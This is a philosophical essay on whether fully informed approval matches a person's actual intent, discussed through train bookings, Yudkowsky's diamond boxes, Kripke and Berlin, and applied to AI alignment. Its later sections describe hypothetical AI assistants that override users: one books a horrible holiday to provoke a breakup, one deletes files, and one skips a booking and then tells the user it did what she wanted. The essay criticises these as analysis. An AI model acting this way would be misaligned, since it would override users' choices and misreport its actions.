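# Would a fully informed person's approval match what they actually intended?

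## Intent, approval and the fully informed person

A person's *actual intent* is what they meant by a request when they made it. Their *counterfactual informed approval* is the approval they would give an action if they knew certain facts and had thought the matter over. Anyone who acts for somebody else (a lawyer, a doctor, a friend, a piece of software) can aim at either one. The choice usually makes no difference, because people mostly ask for things they would still approve of if they knew more. But the person may never get to make the informed judgment, and the two aims may not always lead to the same actions.

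In an easy hypothetical case, Maya writes to her assistant, "Please book me the 9 a.m. train on Saturday." The assistant knows that her sister is having a birthday lunch in another city that day. The train is running, has ordinary seats at the ordinary fare, and arrives an hour before lunch, so the assistant books one of those seats. Maya intended exactly that, and she would still approve if she knew everything about the train, the fare and the lunch. If one of these facts were different, what she intended and what she would approve of when fully informed might not match.

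### Intending a result and seeing it coming

People often bring about outcomes they foresee but do not intend. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) offer a test for distinguishing intended outcomes from merely foreseen ones. They wrote it with AI systems in mind, but it draws on the philosophy of action and works just as well on people. The test is whether a different action would have been just as good from the agent's point of view if it had been certain to bring about the same outcome. If so, the agent intended that outcome.

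In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he would have received the insurance money anyway, he would have had no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car would have burned whatever he did, he would still have had a reason to light the fire, because leaving the garage alone would have brought him no money. He therefore foresaw the loss of the car but did not intend it.

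The simple test stumbles when someone acts for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants to look good to her friends and likes the tax deduction, and no one of these would be enough to part her from the money. Guaranteeing just one of them may not make keeping the money as attractive as giving it. So Ward and colleagues look for a set of outcomes, Y, that passes the test jointly. Leaving aside a further clause about chance, their condition for an agent who follows policy π when it could have followed π′ is:

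E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcomes in Y fixed as π would have left them]

Here E[U] is the agent's expected utility, and no smaller set than Y may satisfy the inequality. Alice's donation also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, and without the requirement that Y be the smallest such set, the newsletter could be included in Y and count as something she intended.

Lawyers have drawn much the same distinction for longer. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, distinguishes *direct* intent, where the result is the person's aim, from *oblique* intent, where the result is a virtually certain side effect of something else they aim at. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb goes off. English courts have accepted oblique intent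 as enough for murder in some cases. This makes sense for deciding whom to blame, but less sense for interpreting requests. Maya knows that taking the 9 a.m. train means setting an alarm for seven. An assistant who took the alarm to be part of her aim might make sure she got up at seven even if the lunch were cancelled.

A person does intend the means she chooses to reach a goal. Ashton cites a defendant who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the bribe was his means of exposing corruption. Similarly, Maya intends both to be at the lunch and to have the ticket, though she would stop wanting the ticket if she could be sure of reaching the lunch without it.

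Intent also depends on what the agent believes at the time. In a case that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running him over, because he did not know who was in the road.

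### Wording, purpose and tacit limits

People make requests, like other actions, to get something done. A request has *wording*, a *purpose* and *tacit limits*, and the wording matters least. Maya's words mention a train and a time, but her purpose is to be at her sister's lunch. A purpose is the end for which a person makes a request, as that person conceives it. This leaves out ends that somebody else might read into Maya's request, such as making up for having missed last year's lunch. The tacit limits are things the request excludes although she did not think of them, such as spending her rent on a first-class seat or paying with her sister's card.

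An instruction can be followed to the letter without giving the person what they intended. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) retells the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish. A more everyday example comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-superseded edition of the company's public description of how its AI models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. This fits the words and, in a sense, the purpose, since it clears the desktop, but it breaks a limit the user never stated.

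How can a limit be part of what someone meant if it never crossed their mind? Ludwig Wittgenstein discussed a similar puzzle in notes from the 1930s, available as the Wittgenstein Project's *Brown Book*. A man orders "Bring me a brick." We might say that he means all four words because his language contrasts the sentence with others, such as "Take these two bricks away." But he need not have had those other sentences in mind when he spoke, just as people don't usually run through the alternatives before asking for a train ticket.

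The limit seems to be Maya's because she would object at once if somebody proposed the first-class fare. Saying what she meant in cases her request didn't clearly cover therefore already requires asking what she would say about an option she never considered. This is a large part of why informed approval looks like a plausible account of intent. But this counterfactual changes very little, since Maya learns only that the option exists and answers as the person she already is.

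Maya's intent also leaves some matters undecided. Gabriel points to the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, with details for the person to fill in later. Maya has not decided between a window and an aisle seat, so either falls within what she meant.

### Approval and the informed self

*Approval* is a person's favourable judgment of an action or result put before them. Because they only have to judge the option, not come up with it, they can approve of things they would never have thought to ask for. Merely putting up with something, as Maya does with the seven o'clock alarm, is not approval in any interesting sense.

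People's actual approval is easy to obtain. If the assistant reports "All booked!" and leaves out that the seat cost ten times the usual fare, Maya will thank it. The obvious fix is to ask what she would say if she knew. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based a design for an artificial agent on this idea. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes the agent as taking whichever action a scores highest on V(a), a measure of how good the person in charge of the agent would judge that action to be after thinking about it. Christiano added that a formal definition of V needs formal definitions of "the operator" (the person in charge) and of "upon reflection."

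Those two debts are easier to keep in view if the notation carries them. Write informed approval as

A(p, i, o)

where p is a person, o is an option, and i is the *idealization*, the full description of the counterfactual. The value is 1 if p would approve of o under i, and 0 otherwise. The idealization has to state what the person learns and how they learn it (reading about a delay is one thing, standing on the platform another), how long they reflect, whether they answer before the event or after it, and what question they answer. "Is this good?" and "Is this what you had in mind?" can get different replies from the same well-informed person. The *informed self* is the person as they would be under a given idealization. "Fully informed" sounds as if it named a single such self, but it leaves most of these choices open.

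M(p, r, o) is true when option o falls within what person p meant by request r. It doesn't include i, because what Maya meant on the evening she wrote doesn't depend on which idealization we apply to her afterwards. So if two idealizations lead to opposite results for the same option, at least one result doesn't match what she meant. How often this happens matters a good deal to the question of whether informed approval matches intent.

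Every option open to the assistant then falls into one of four classes.

| Class of option | What it might hold in Maya's case |
|---|---|
| Intended and approved | An ordinary seat on the 9 a.m. train |
| Intended but not approved | The same seat, if some fact she lacks would turn her against it |
| Approved but not intended | Flowers for her sister, which she never mentioned, if she would be delighted to find them ordered |
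| Neither | A first-class seat at ten times the fare |

*Convergence* is the claim that the two middle cells are empty, or in symbols that A(p, i, o) = M(p, r, o) for every option. A helper who aims at informed approval will fail to do what Maya asked when an option is intended but not approved, and may do things she did not ask for when an option is approved but not intended. Christiano's formula makes the second problem worse, because it selects the option with the *highest* approval. If the ticket with flowers scores above the ticket alone, the agent buys flowers, even though Maya would have approved of the plain ticket too.

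### A sign of intent, or the thing itself

Convergence comes in two strengths, and it is easy to argue for one and take oneself to have shown the other.

*Evidential convergence* is the claim that informed approval is a reliable sign of actual intent, even if it is sometimes wrong. If informed approval correctly indicated what people had really meant for ninety-seven out of a hundred options, an assistant with no better source would do well to rely on it.

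*Constitutive convergence* is the claim that actual intent is nothing more than informed approval, so what Maya meant is simply what she would approve of if informed. On this view, even three mismatches in a hundred would refute the claim, unless the idealization is at fault. Louis's case is a problem for this view. He may well be pleased if told who the pedestrian was, yet he did not intend to run his uncle over. A defender can answer that Louis made no request, and that requests leave open how they are fulfilled in a way that deeds do not. This answer has some force, but it gives up the idea that informed approval explains intention in general and relies instead on what is special about requests. One attempt to argue from informed approval to what a person meant concerns just such a request, and is built on Eliezer Yudkowsky's case about diamonds.

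Data can support the evidential claim fairly directly if they include an independent record of what people meant and a record of what they approve of once they know more. No amount of such data could establish the constitutive claim, because approval would also match intent perfectly if it were only a perfect sign of it. A clear mismatch does count against the constitutive claim, but its defenders can always reply that the people in the study had learned the wrong things or thought for too short a time. Most findings from courts, hospitals and laboratories therefore bear on the evidential claim, and the constitutive claim remains a matter for philosophical argument.

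### Why AI designers have to choose

A human assistant can get by without a theory of intent and approval, but someone who trains an AI system has to decide what counts as success. Gabriel lists six candidates. The system could follow instructions (what I tell it to do), expressed intentions (what I mean), revealed preferences (what my behaviour shows I prefer), informed preferences (what I would want if I were rational and informed), my interests (what is objectively good for me), or values (what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that). Hardly anyone defends following instructions literally, and each of the other options has drawbacks. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Behaviour is a poor guide because many different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and because people who have had little learn to want little. Informed preferences correct for ignorance,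 but somebody has to design the correction, and a person with all the facts may still want to do harm.

Informed approval is similar to the informed preferences on Gabriel's list but slightly more permissive, since Maya might approve of flowers that even her informed self would not have thought to want. Current training doesn't quite measure either. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) says developers mostly use revealed preferences, for instance by having people rank a model's outputs. Those people judge with whatever information they have.

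In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI argued that models must understand people's intentions and values to act well where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. In a passage on this tension, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company rejects both literal obedience and the pursuit of immediate approval. It asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or time to think, and gives the example of an angry email that the user might regret sending. The model may raise the concern, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made," so the prediction does not permit it to act.

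## The argument that informed approval reveals what a person meant

Fred asks a friend to give him box A. He wants a diamond and has guessed that it is in box A, but the friend knows that it is in box B. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early essay on what a benevolent AI should aim at, used this case to explain the sense in which Fred wants box B even though he asked for box A. The friend could hand over box A and see no problem, since Fred got what he chose. Yudkowsky thinks there is a problem, and he states it in four ways:

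1. Opening box A would disappoint Fred, and opening box B would have made him happier.
2. Fred would predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B, while box B would have left him satisfied.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen box B.

All four are true of Fred, but they are different claims, because each can be true when the other three are false. Suppose Fred wants box A for its carved lid and would keep it whatever the other box held. He may still feel let down when he finds it empty, and finding a diamond would have cheered him up more. Or he may open it happily and only wish for the diamond ten years later, when he is short of money.

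Suppose Fred just wants something to keep his buttons in. He would have taken box B if somebody had mentioned the diamond, but nobody does, so he takes box A and keeps his buttons in it. Or suppose he does want the diamond, but only as the prize for a fair guess. If he had known the answer in advance, he would have thought it cheating to take box B. He guesses box A and loses it on the way home before opening it.

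Fred's reason for wanting the box is part of his actual intent, and what he would have chosen if he had known the facts is close to his informed approval. The button-keeper and the fair guesser are a problem for anyone who equates actual intent with informed approval. The button-keeper would have chosen a diamond he wasn't thinking of when he asked, and the fair guesser would have turned down what he was trying to get.

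### From wanting to meaning

Yudkowsky does not claim that Fred *meant* box B. His case does supply the materials for an argument that informed approval picks out what Fred meant:

1. Fred asked for box A because he wanted the diamond and believed it was there.
2. What he meant by the request therefore covers whatever would get him the diamond within his tacit limits.
3. Telling him where the diamond is would correct his belief and change nothing else about what he wants.
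4. Once told, he would approve of exactly the options that get him the diamond within those limits.
5. So the options he would approve of once told are the options that fall within what he meant.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 4, and neither seems specific to diamonds. The argument may therefore seem to apply to any person and any request, not just to Fred and his.

Premise 1 is true because the story stipulates it. In real life, the friend would have to find out whether Fred wants a diamond or likes the lid, and he couldn't tell from the words "box A, please."

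Premise 2 moves from what Fred wanted to what he meant, and older cases of the same form make this step look natural. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) imagined a person about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, the official may seize him and turn him back without any real infringement of his liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river." But where there is only a danger of harm, Mill held that nobody but the traveller can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk, so the official should only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious or too absorbed to think. Nearly everyone wants to stay out of the river, but the official can only guess how much this man wants to reach the other bank. Isaiah Berlin later warned that such guesses easily become coercion in the name of a person's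 "real" self.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1981) described a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. If the man does drink it, he still acts rationally relative to his false belief.

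Williams also noticed that we can describe the man's desire in two ways. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, a desire that exists only because of his mistake, and he wants to drink gin, a desire that the mistake leads him to connect with the wrong bottle. This distinction helps answer the objection to premise 2 that by "box A" Fred meant box A. He did mean it, since people intend the means they choose, but if his mistake were corrected he would stop wanting that box and still want the diamond. So premise 2 is true if what he meant is his purpose and limits, but false if it has to include the box he named. The friend may not need to decide between these readings. Yudkowsky's list of ways to help includes telling Fred to ask for the other box, letting him look inside both, and quietly moving the diamond into box A, which satisfies both the wording and the purpose.

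### What he would have said if asked

For premise 2 to hold, what Fred meant must cover a possibility he may never have considered, that the diamond is somewhere else. People can mean more than they think of, as the man who ordered a brick did. What they mean can also have tacit limits. In Wittgenstein's (1953) *Philosophical Investigations*, someone who says, "Show the children a game," can object that he didn't mean gambling with dice, even if dice never occurred to him.

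Wittgenstein develops the idea through the example of a pupil who is learning to add 2. The pupil continues the series correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests that he meant 1002 to come after 1000, though he almost certainly never thought about that step. Wittgenstein allows the teacher to say this, and takes it to mean roughly that if somebody had asked him then what comes after 1000, he would have replied "1002." In a later remark, he adds that even such a conditional "does say something about the past."

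This resembles informed approval, since both rest on an answer that nobody actually gave. But Wittgenstein puts his question to the teacher as he was *then*, with the beliefs he had then. If the friend had asked Fred at that moment which box to hand over, Fred would have said box A. To find out Fred's purpose, the friend has to ask, "And if the diamond turns out to be in box B?" Fred would say, "Then box B, obviously." He has learned nothing, so he is still the person who made the request. (English contract law has a similar device, an imaginary "officious bystander" who puts such questions to the parties.) Fred's answer matches what an informed Fred would say, provided that learning where the diamond is changes nothing about him except his mistaken belief.

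Wittgenstein did not offer the conditional as a definition either. When he asks how to judge whether a teacher meant a certain step, he points to the teacher's mastery of arithmetic and to the fact that he taught the series in the usual way. He says that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it connect the words "Let's play a game of chess" with the rules of chess. If he is right, what people mean by their requests depends partly on customs they share with others, and studying what they would later approve of will not reveal those customs.

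### Kripke's objection

Some philosophers have gone further than Wittgenstein by trying to define meaning by what a person is disposed to answer. Saul Kripke attacked this view in a 1982 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the dispute. If a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, a sceptic can suggest that by "plus" she has always meant "quus," an operation that gives the ordinary sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. All her past calculations fit both operations, so the question is what makes it true that she meant plus.

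Kripke objected to the natural reply that she would have said 125 if asked for 68 + 57. His general complaint was that how she *would* respond does not settle how she *should*. He also argued that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies, and that they include mistakes. A person who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to be able to say that this is wrong given what she means by "plus," but we cannot if her answers define what she means.

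So perhaps we should ask what she would say under ideal conditions, with a bigger brain, a longer life and no mistakes. Kripke replies, as *A Critique of Kripke's Finitude Argument* reconstructs him, that we have no idea what somebody would say if given extra brain matter or a life-prolonging elixir. She might go insane. We can be sure she would give the right sums only if we stipulate that the conditions let her carry out her intention to add, but that stipulation assumes what she means, which is what we were trying to explain.

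Constitutive convergence, the claim that what Fred meant *is* what he would approve of if informed, has the same problem. Some ways of informing Fred would spoil the result, such as a course of lectures so long that he stops caring about diamonds. If a defender excludes the lectures because they would distort what Fred meant, the definition is circular. Evidential convergence avoids this objection because it treats approval as a sign of intent, so its defenders can use other signs to decide which approvals to trust.

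The best reply is to describe the ideal conditions without mentioning meaning at all. Jared Warren tried this for arithmetic in 2020, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines his proposal at length. Warren calls a situation normal if nothing inside or outside the woman interferes with her general cognitive functioning. For example, she is not drunk or exhausted, and there is nothing mind-altering in the air. She means addition if she gives the sum in the great majority of normal situations, and her wrong answers become vanishingly rare relative to her right ones as the number of questions grows. Kripke had said that a little experimentation would show that looking for such a description is futile, but Guardo (2012) points out in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* that Kripke never proved this.

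The encyclopedia's objection to Warren is that the woman might mean some other operation and be making a mistake whenever she reliably gives the sum. She could do this even when clear-headed, and adding a clause that she means addition would make the account circular again. Requests are easier than arithmetic in one respect, because Fred faces two boxes rather than infinitely many sums. His idealized conditions can be described as "awake, sober, and told in one sentence where the diamond is", which doesn't mention what he meant, so the reply works rather well for the original Fred. It doesn't work for the button-keeper, who is just as awake and sober when he eagerly accepts the diamond.

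It does not help with the fair guesser either. Guardo, who ultimately rejects the ideal-conditions view, discusses dispositions that philosophers call *finkish*, where the test removes the disposition it is meant to reveal. For example, a safety switch can make a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. Similarly, telling the fair guesser where the diamond is removes his willingness to accept it.

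Crispin Wright's account of intention comes closer to constitutive convergence. It also avoids the charge of circularity, because Wright does not try to explain intention in more basic terms. He holds that a person's best judgment about what she intends determines what she intends. But that judgment answers the question "What do you intend?", and she can make it without learning anything new about diamonds. Wright's account gives no special authority to her answer to "Would you be pleased with this?"

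### What learning has to leave alone

Premise 3 holds for information about where a diamond is. This is *means-correcting information*, which changes the action that serves a person's purpose but not the purpose itself. *End-changing information* changes the purpose. Williams thought that deliberation can also change a person's purpose, since someone who imagines a hoped-for outcome more concretely may lose the desire for it. He also held that an unknown fact gives a person a reason only if its relevance is "fairly close and immediate." Otherwise, we say only that the person *would* have a reason if they knew the fact.

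Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction by degrees. An extrapolation of what somebody wants is short-distance if they would readily agree once they heard it explained, medium-distance if they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect, and long-distance if they would find it incomprehensible. The Fred who knows about box B is so near to the actual Fred that, in Yudkowsky's words, "we skip over the intervening step of extrapolation" and just say that Fred wants box B. That nearness makes the case persuasive, but it also makes it a poor guide to cases that need a larger extrapolation. Yudkowsky thinks that a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point of ready agreement, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him.

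Some arithmetic makes it clearer what has to stay fixed. Suppose Fred values a box with the diamond at 100 and an empty box at 0, and is 80 per cent confident that the diamond is in box A.

| Box Fred gets | Value if the diamond is in box A | Value if the diamond is in box B | Expected value, given Fred's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 100 | 0 | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 |
| Box B | 0 | 100 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100 = 20 |

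He asks for box A because 80 is more than 20. The diamond is actually in box B, and once he knows this, box A is worth 0 to him and box B is worth 100. The values in the middle columns stay the same, but he no longer gives any weight to the possibility that the diamond is in box A.

More true information does not always help. Suppose box A is empty but has a jeweller's label, and such labels are four times as likely to be on a box that holds a diamond as on one that doesn't. If Fred learns only about the label, his odds on box A rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and he becomes about 94 per cent confident that the diamond is there. The idealization therefore has to include the facts that matter, and the friend can't choose those facts without already knowing, or guessing, that Fred wants the diamond.

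To see when approval and intent must agree, let G(o, s) be 1 if option o, in state of the world s, would achieve the purpose without breaking a tacit limit, and 0 otherwise. Let s* be the true state. What Fred meant then covers an option just when G(o, s*) = 1. Let u(o, s) be the value he placed on each option in each state when he made the request, and X the set of options he was choosing from. After learning s* he may have different values, u′, and may face a different set of options, X′. His informed approval is sure to match what he meant if four conditions hold:

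1. *The information corrects means only.* The options in X with the highest u(o, s*) are exactly those for which G(o, s*) = 1, so achieving the purpose is still the best he can do.
2. *Learning leaves his ends alone.* u′ is the same as u.
3. *The options stay the same.* X′ is the same as X.
4. *The question is which option is best.* He approves of an option when no other has a higher value.

By condition 4, informed Fred approves of the options in X′ that score highest on u′. By conditions 2 and 3, these are the options in X that score highest on u, and by condition 1, those are the options that fall within what he meant. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two of them can fail in ways that cancel out.

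Each condition can fail in ordinary circumstances. Suppose Fred now has the diamond and asks his friend to insure it. The policy costs 2, the chance of theft is 5 per cent, and a theft would cost him 100, so going without insurance has an expected cost of 5. No theft occurs. If Fred had known this, he would have preferred to save the 2, even with the same values and options. But it would be strange to conclude that by "insure it" he meant "don't insure it." He wanted cover against something he could not foresee, and full information removes the need for cover, which violates condition 1.

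Condition 2 fails if the lectures put Fred off diamonds. Yudkowsky deliberately drops this condition in a later case, where he extrapolates Fred's wish to kill a man named Steve by considering what the better person Fred hopes to become would want. Condition 3 fails if the friend tells Fred about a box C, worth 150 to him, which he had never heard of. Box B is then no longer the best option, although it is still what he meant by his request, if not what he literally said. Condition 4 fails if the friend asks only whether Fred would be glad of something. If Fred is glad of anything worth more than 50, he would approve of a sum of money worth 60 to him, which is not a diamond. Asking for the best option can also be too strict. If two boxes held diamonds worth 90 and 100 to him, either would satisfy the request as he meant it, but he would approve only of the one worth 100.

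A defender can try to save condition 2 by describing the outcomes in more detail. If Fred would be horrified to learn that the diamond was stolen, we can say that he valued "a stolen diamond" at −50 all along and only learned which outcome he was going to get. That seems right here, because he would have ruled out a stolen diamond at once if the friend had asked, so it was a tacit limit. But the same move can redescribe any change of heart as a corrected belief, even one that takes ten years and a religious conversion. In a case like that, the numbers no longer describe Fred's purpose as he conceived it when he asked for the box.

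### "What H wants"

These conditions matter for AI because influential descriptions of the goal can be read as aiming at either target. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do." Researchers now call this *intent alignment*, where the intent is the AI's, not the operator's. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The statement "it is trying to do what H wants" is false if read *de re*, as a claim about the particular thing the assistant is trying to do, because it is trying to buy apples. The statement is true if read *de dicto*, as a claim about the aim under that description, because the assistant is trying to do whatever H wants and is mistaken about which fruit H prefers.

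Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading, so that alignment concerns an assistant's motives and not its knowledge. A friend who hands over box A without knowing better is aligned with Fred, but one who knows better and doesn't care probably isn't. An aligned assistant would also have to weigh how much the choice of fruit matters to H against how annoying it would be to ask.

None of this settles what it means for H to want something, and Christiano called that phrase "even more problematic" than "trying." He later explained in discussion that he used "want" for "some hard-to-define idealization rather than some narrow concept." Suppose H asks for oranges but would have asked for apples after a month of reading about nutrition. The definition allows an assistant to bring the oranges H meant or the apples H may "want" in the idealized sense.

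The forum post *Alignment* (Trott, 2024) also conflates the two targets. It proposes instructing a future AI to do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted you to do." Trott is confident about this partly because a smarter system will be better at understanding "the intended meaning." That is a reason to expect the AI to understand the instruction, but not to think that the person's considered wishes would match what they meant by any request of their own. One commenter answered with a long list of objections to extrapolating anybody's wishes, including Richard Ngo's point that "there is no canonical way to scale [a human] up," so somebody has to make arbitrary choices about how the wiser version of the person comes about. Those choices hardly matter in a case like Fred's, with two boxes and one diamond. An assistant trained only on such cases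 could therefore be aiming at either target, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour.

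## Cases where information changes what the person wants

Suppose the railway cancels Maya's 9 a.m. train, and her assistant books the 9.30, which still gets her to her sister's lunch on time. When she finds out, she will probably say that this is what she meant. The cancellation changes which ticket serves her purpose, which is still to be at the lunch.

Now suppose the train is running, but the assistant has seen a message in which Maya's sister tells a cousin that Maya is exhausting and that she invited her only because their mother insisted. If Maya read it, she would no longer want to go, and she would turn down the 9 a.m. train, the 9.30 and any other way of getting there. In symbols, M(p, r, o) = 1 for the ordinary seat, because she asked for it and meant it, but A(p, i, o) = 0 under any idealization i in which she reads the message.

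An assistant that aimed at informed approval would therefore not book the seat. On Saturday morning Maya, still unaware of the message, would be on the platform without a ticket. She could fairly complain that the assistant hadn't done what she asked, and it would be a poor excuse for the assistant to say she had never really meant it.

These two versions suggest a test for whether a fact corrects the person's means or changes her end. The test is how she would respond after learning the fact and seeing what the helper proposes to do about it. "That is what I meant" would show that the fact corrected the means, while "I have changed my mind" would show that it changed the end.

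Constitutive convergence has trouble explaining why people ever give the second reply. If what Maya meant is whatever she would approve of once informed, then she could learn from news what she had meant all along, but she could never change her mind about a request because of it. Yet after reading the message, she would say that she no longer wants the ticket, not that she never asked for it.

### Berlin's objection

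Isaiah Berlin made the best-known objection to equating what people would approve if fully informed with what they actually intend in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969). Writing about political coercion, he accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. Anyone who does this claims to know what people need better than they do. Berlin argued that it follows, at most, that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the person coercing them.

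The problem begins when the coercer also claims that these people are already aiming at the thing they resist, because a hidden rational self inside them wills it. A ruler who believes this can ignore what people say they want, and even torture them, on behalf of their "real" selves. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what X would choose "if he were something he is not" with what X actually seeks and chooses.

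The inference he blocks is this one:

1. X would choose option o if X were wiser or better informed.
2. Therefore X has already chosen o.

Berlin can accept the premise, that o would be good for X, and that somebody may occasionally be right to impose it. He denies that X has therefore willed o, which would mean that nobody is coercing X. An assistant that leaves Maya's ticket unbooked to spare her feelings is being paternalistic, and might conceivably be right. If it then tells her that it did what she wanted, it is impersonating her by presenting its own decision as hers.

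This counts against constitutive convergence but not against evidential convergence. It also doesn't affect the cases of Fred's diamond and Mill's unsafe bridge, because there the helper can point to something the person already wants, and the counterfactual is just a convenient way to describe it. Berlin's objection applies when there is no such purpose to point to and the claim about what the person wants rests entirely on the counterfactual.

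### From a glass of milk to a ruined holiday

Many requests are harder to classify than Maya's. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes Lonnie, who is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, an imaginary Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, knows that Lonnie needs plenty of clear fluids.

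Suppose Railton's Lonnie asks the hotel porter for milk, both to settle his stomach and for a taste of home, and the porter, who has seen many dehydrated tourists, brings water. Water would be roughly what Lonnie meant if he only wanted to settle his stomach, but it doesn't give him a taste of home, and learning the facts need not remove that craving. Railton says that a Lonnie who knew the consequences would no longer want his desire for milk "to be effective," which means he might still want the milk but would rather not act on that desire. He would probably tell the porter, "I'd still love some milk, but I'd better not." He would not be saying that he had meant water, or quite that he had changed his mind.

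Later in Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. He has several more that night and wakes up much better. After a few trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill and to dislike the thought of milk, possibly without ever finding out why. This later Lonnie would approve of the porter's water, but only because of a taste he acquired afterwards, so his approval is weak evidence of what he meant on the first night. A porter who had worked out what Lonnie meant would have brought him a 7-Up, which serves both of the wants behind his request because it is a clear liquid and he finds its familiar taste consoling.

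In another of Yudkowsky's cases, a person would reject the motive behind his own plan. Fred, the man who wanted the diamond, decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that Fred simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. Yet Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's *volition*, his term for what a person wants in the extrapolated sense, though he admits that this conclusion takes a longer extrapolation than the one about boxes.

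If Fred asks a friend to drive him to Steve's house so that he can kill Steve, the friend should refuse, but Fred does mean what he asks. Learning more about Steve might not change his mind. If the friend proved that Steve was harmless, Fred would lose his stated reason and would presumably find another. He would give up the plan if he hated Steve less, but that would be a change in his feelings rather than in what he knows. A Fred who disapproved of the murder would therefore be kinder than the Fred who asked for the ride, as well as better informed.

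Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely modify themselves, we would treat Fred's regret after losing his hatred much like his regret after opening the wrong box. This is doubtful, because people already lose their anger overnight and say the next morning that they meant it at the time, whereas a man who opens an empty box says he thought the diamond was in there.

Still, Fred's objection to killing out of hatred is one he holds now. A friend who refuses to drive him can truthfully say that part of Fred opposes the plan, and saying so isn't impersonation. But Fred has two conflicting attitudes, and his request expresses only one of them.

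Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) build on conflicts like this in *The self-unalignment problem*. In their simple model, a person consists of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns what the parts want into actions. An AI that serves the parts may override the process. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to help choose a nice holiday destination for them and their partner. The AI simulates years of the user's internal dialogue and concludes that the user actually wants to break up, stays only out of fear of living alone, and could overcome that fear by staying at Pete's place. So it books somewhere horrible to provoke a conflict.

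Suppose the AI is right about all of this. After those years of reflection, the user would still say "I have changed my mind," and a horrible hotel is nothing like what they meant by "nice." The informed self may well reject the horrible hotel too, since people can be glad to have left a partner and still resent the trick that caused it. But the informed self's approval still wouldn't match what the user intended, because the informed self wouldn't approve of a nice hotel with the partner either, which is what the user asked for.

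Kulveit and Hadshar pair this with an assistant that errs in the opposite direction. A user asks for help to be more productive at work, and the AI reasons that the user would pay more attention to work if they stopped caring about friends, family, sports and art. Kulveit and Hadshar treat an AI that acts on this as aligned with what the user asked for, but it matches the wording at most, because the user would have rejected the idea at once if asked. Afterwards, the user may approve, because the AI has removed the attachments that would have made them object.

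### Knowledge that comes only with a new self

Maya could read her sister's message and still be much the same person who asked for the ticket. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some knowledge changes the person who gains it. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) describes experiences that are *epistemically* transformative, because a person has to have them to know what they are like, and *personally* transformative, because they change what the person cares about most. Tasting durian for the first time, an example from Crockett's (2026) encyclopedia entry *Transformative Experience*, teaches people something that no description could, but it doesn't usually change their goals in life. Having a child can both teach people what it is like and change what they care about most.

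Paul's opening example is an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. Friends who have already accepted recommend it warmly and say that nobody can understand its value beforehand. But they are now vampires, and the bite may have distorted their desires.

Suppose a man expects Dracula at midnight and asks a friend to bolt the windows. He has read everything about vampires, but he doesn't know what it is like to be one. To find out, he would have to become a vampire. He would then be delighted with his new powers and would approve if the friend had left a window open, though he certainly didn't mean the friend to do that. The diamond case was easy because we could imagine supplying the missing knowledge without changing the person's values, which the friend cannot do here.

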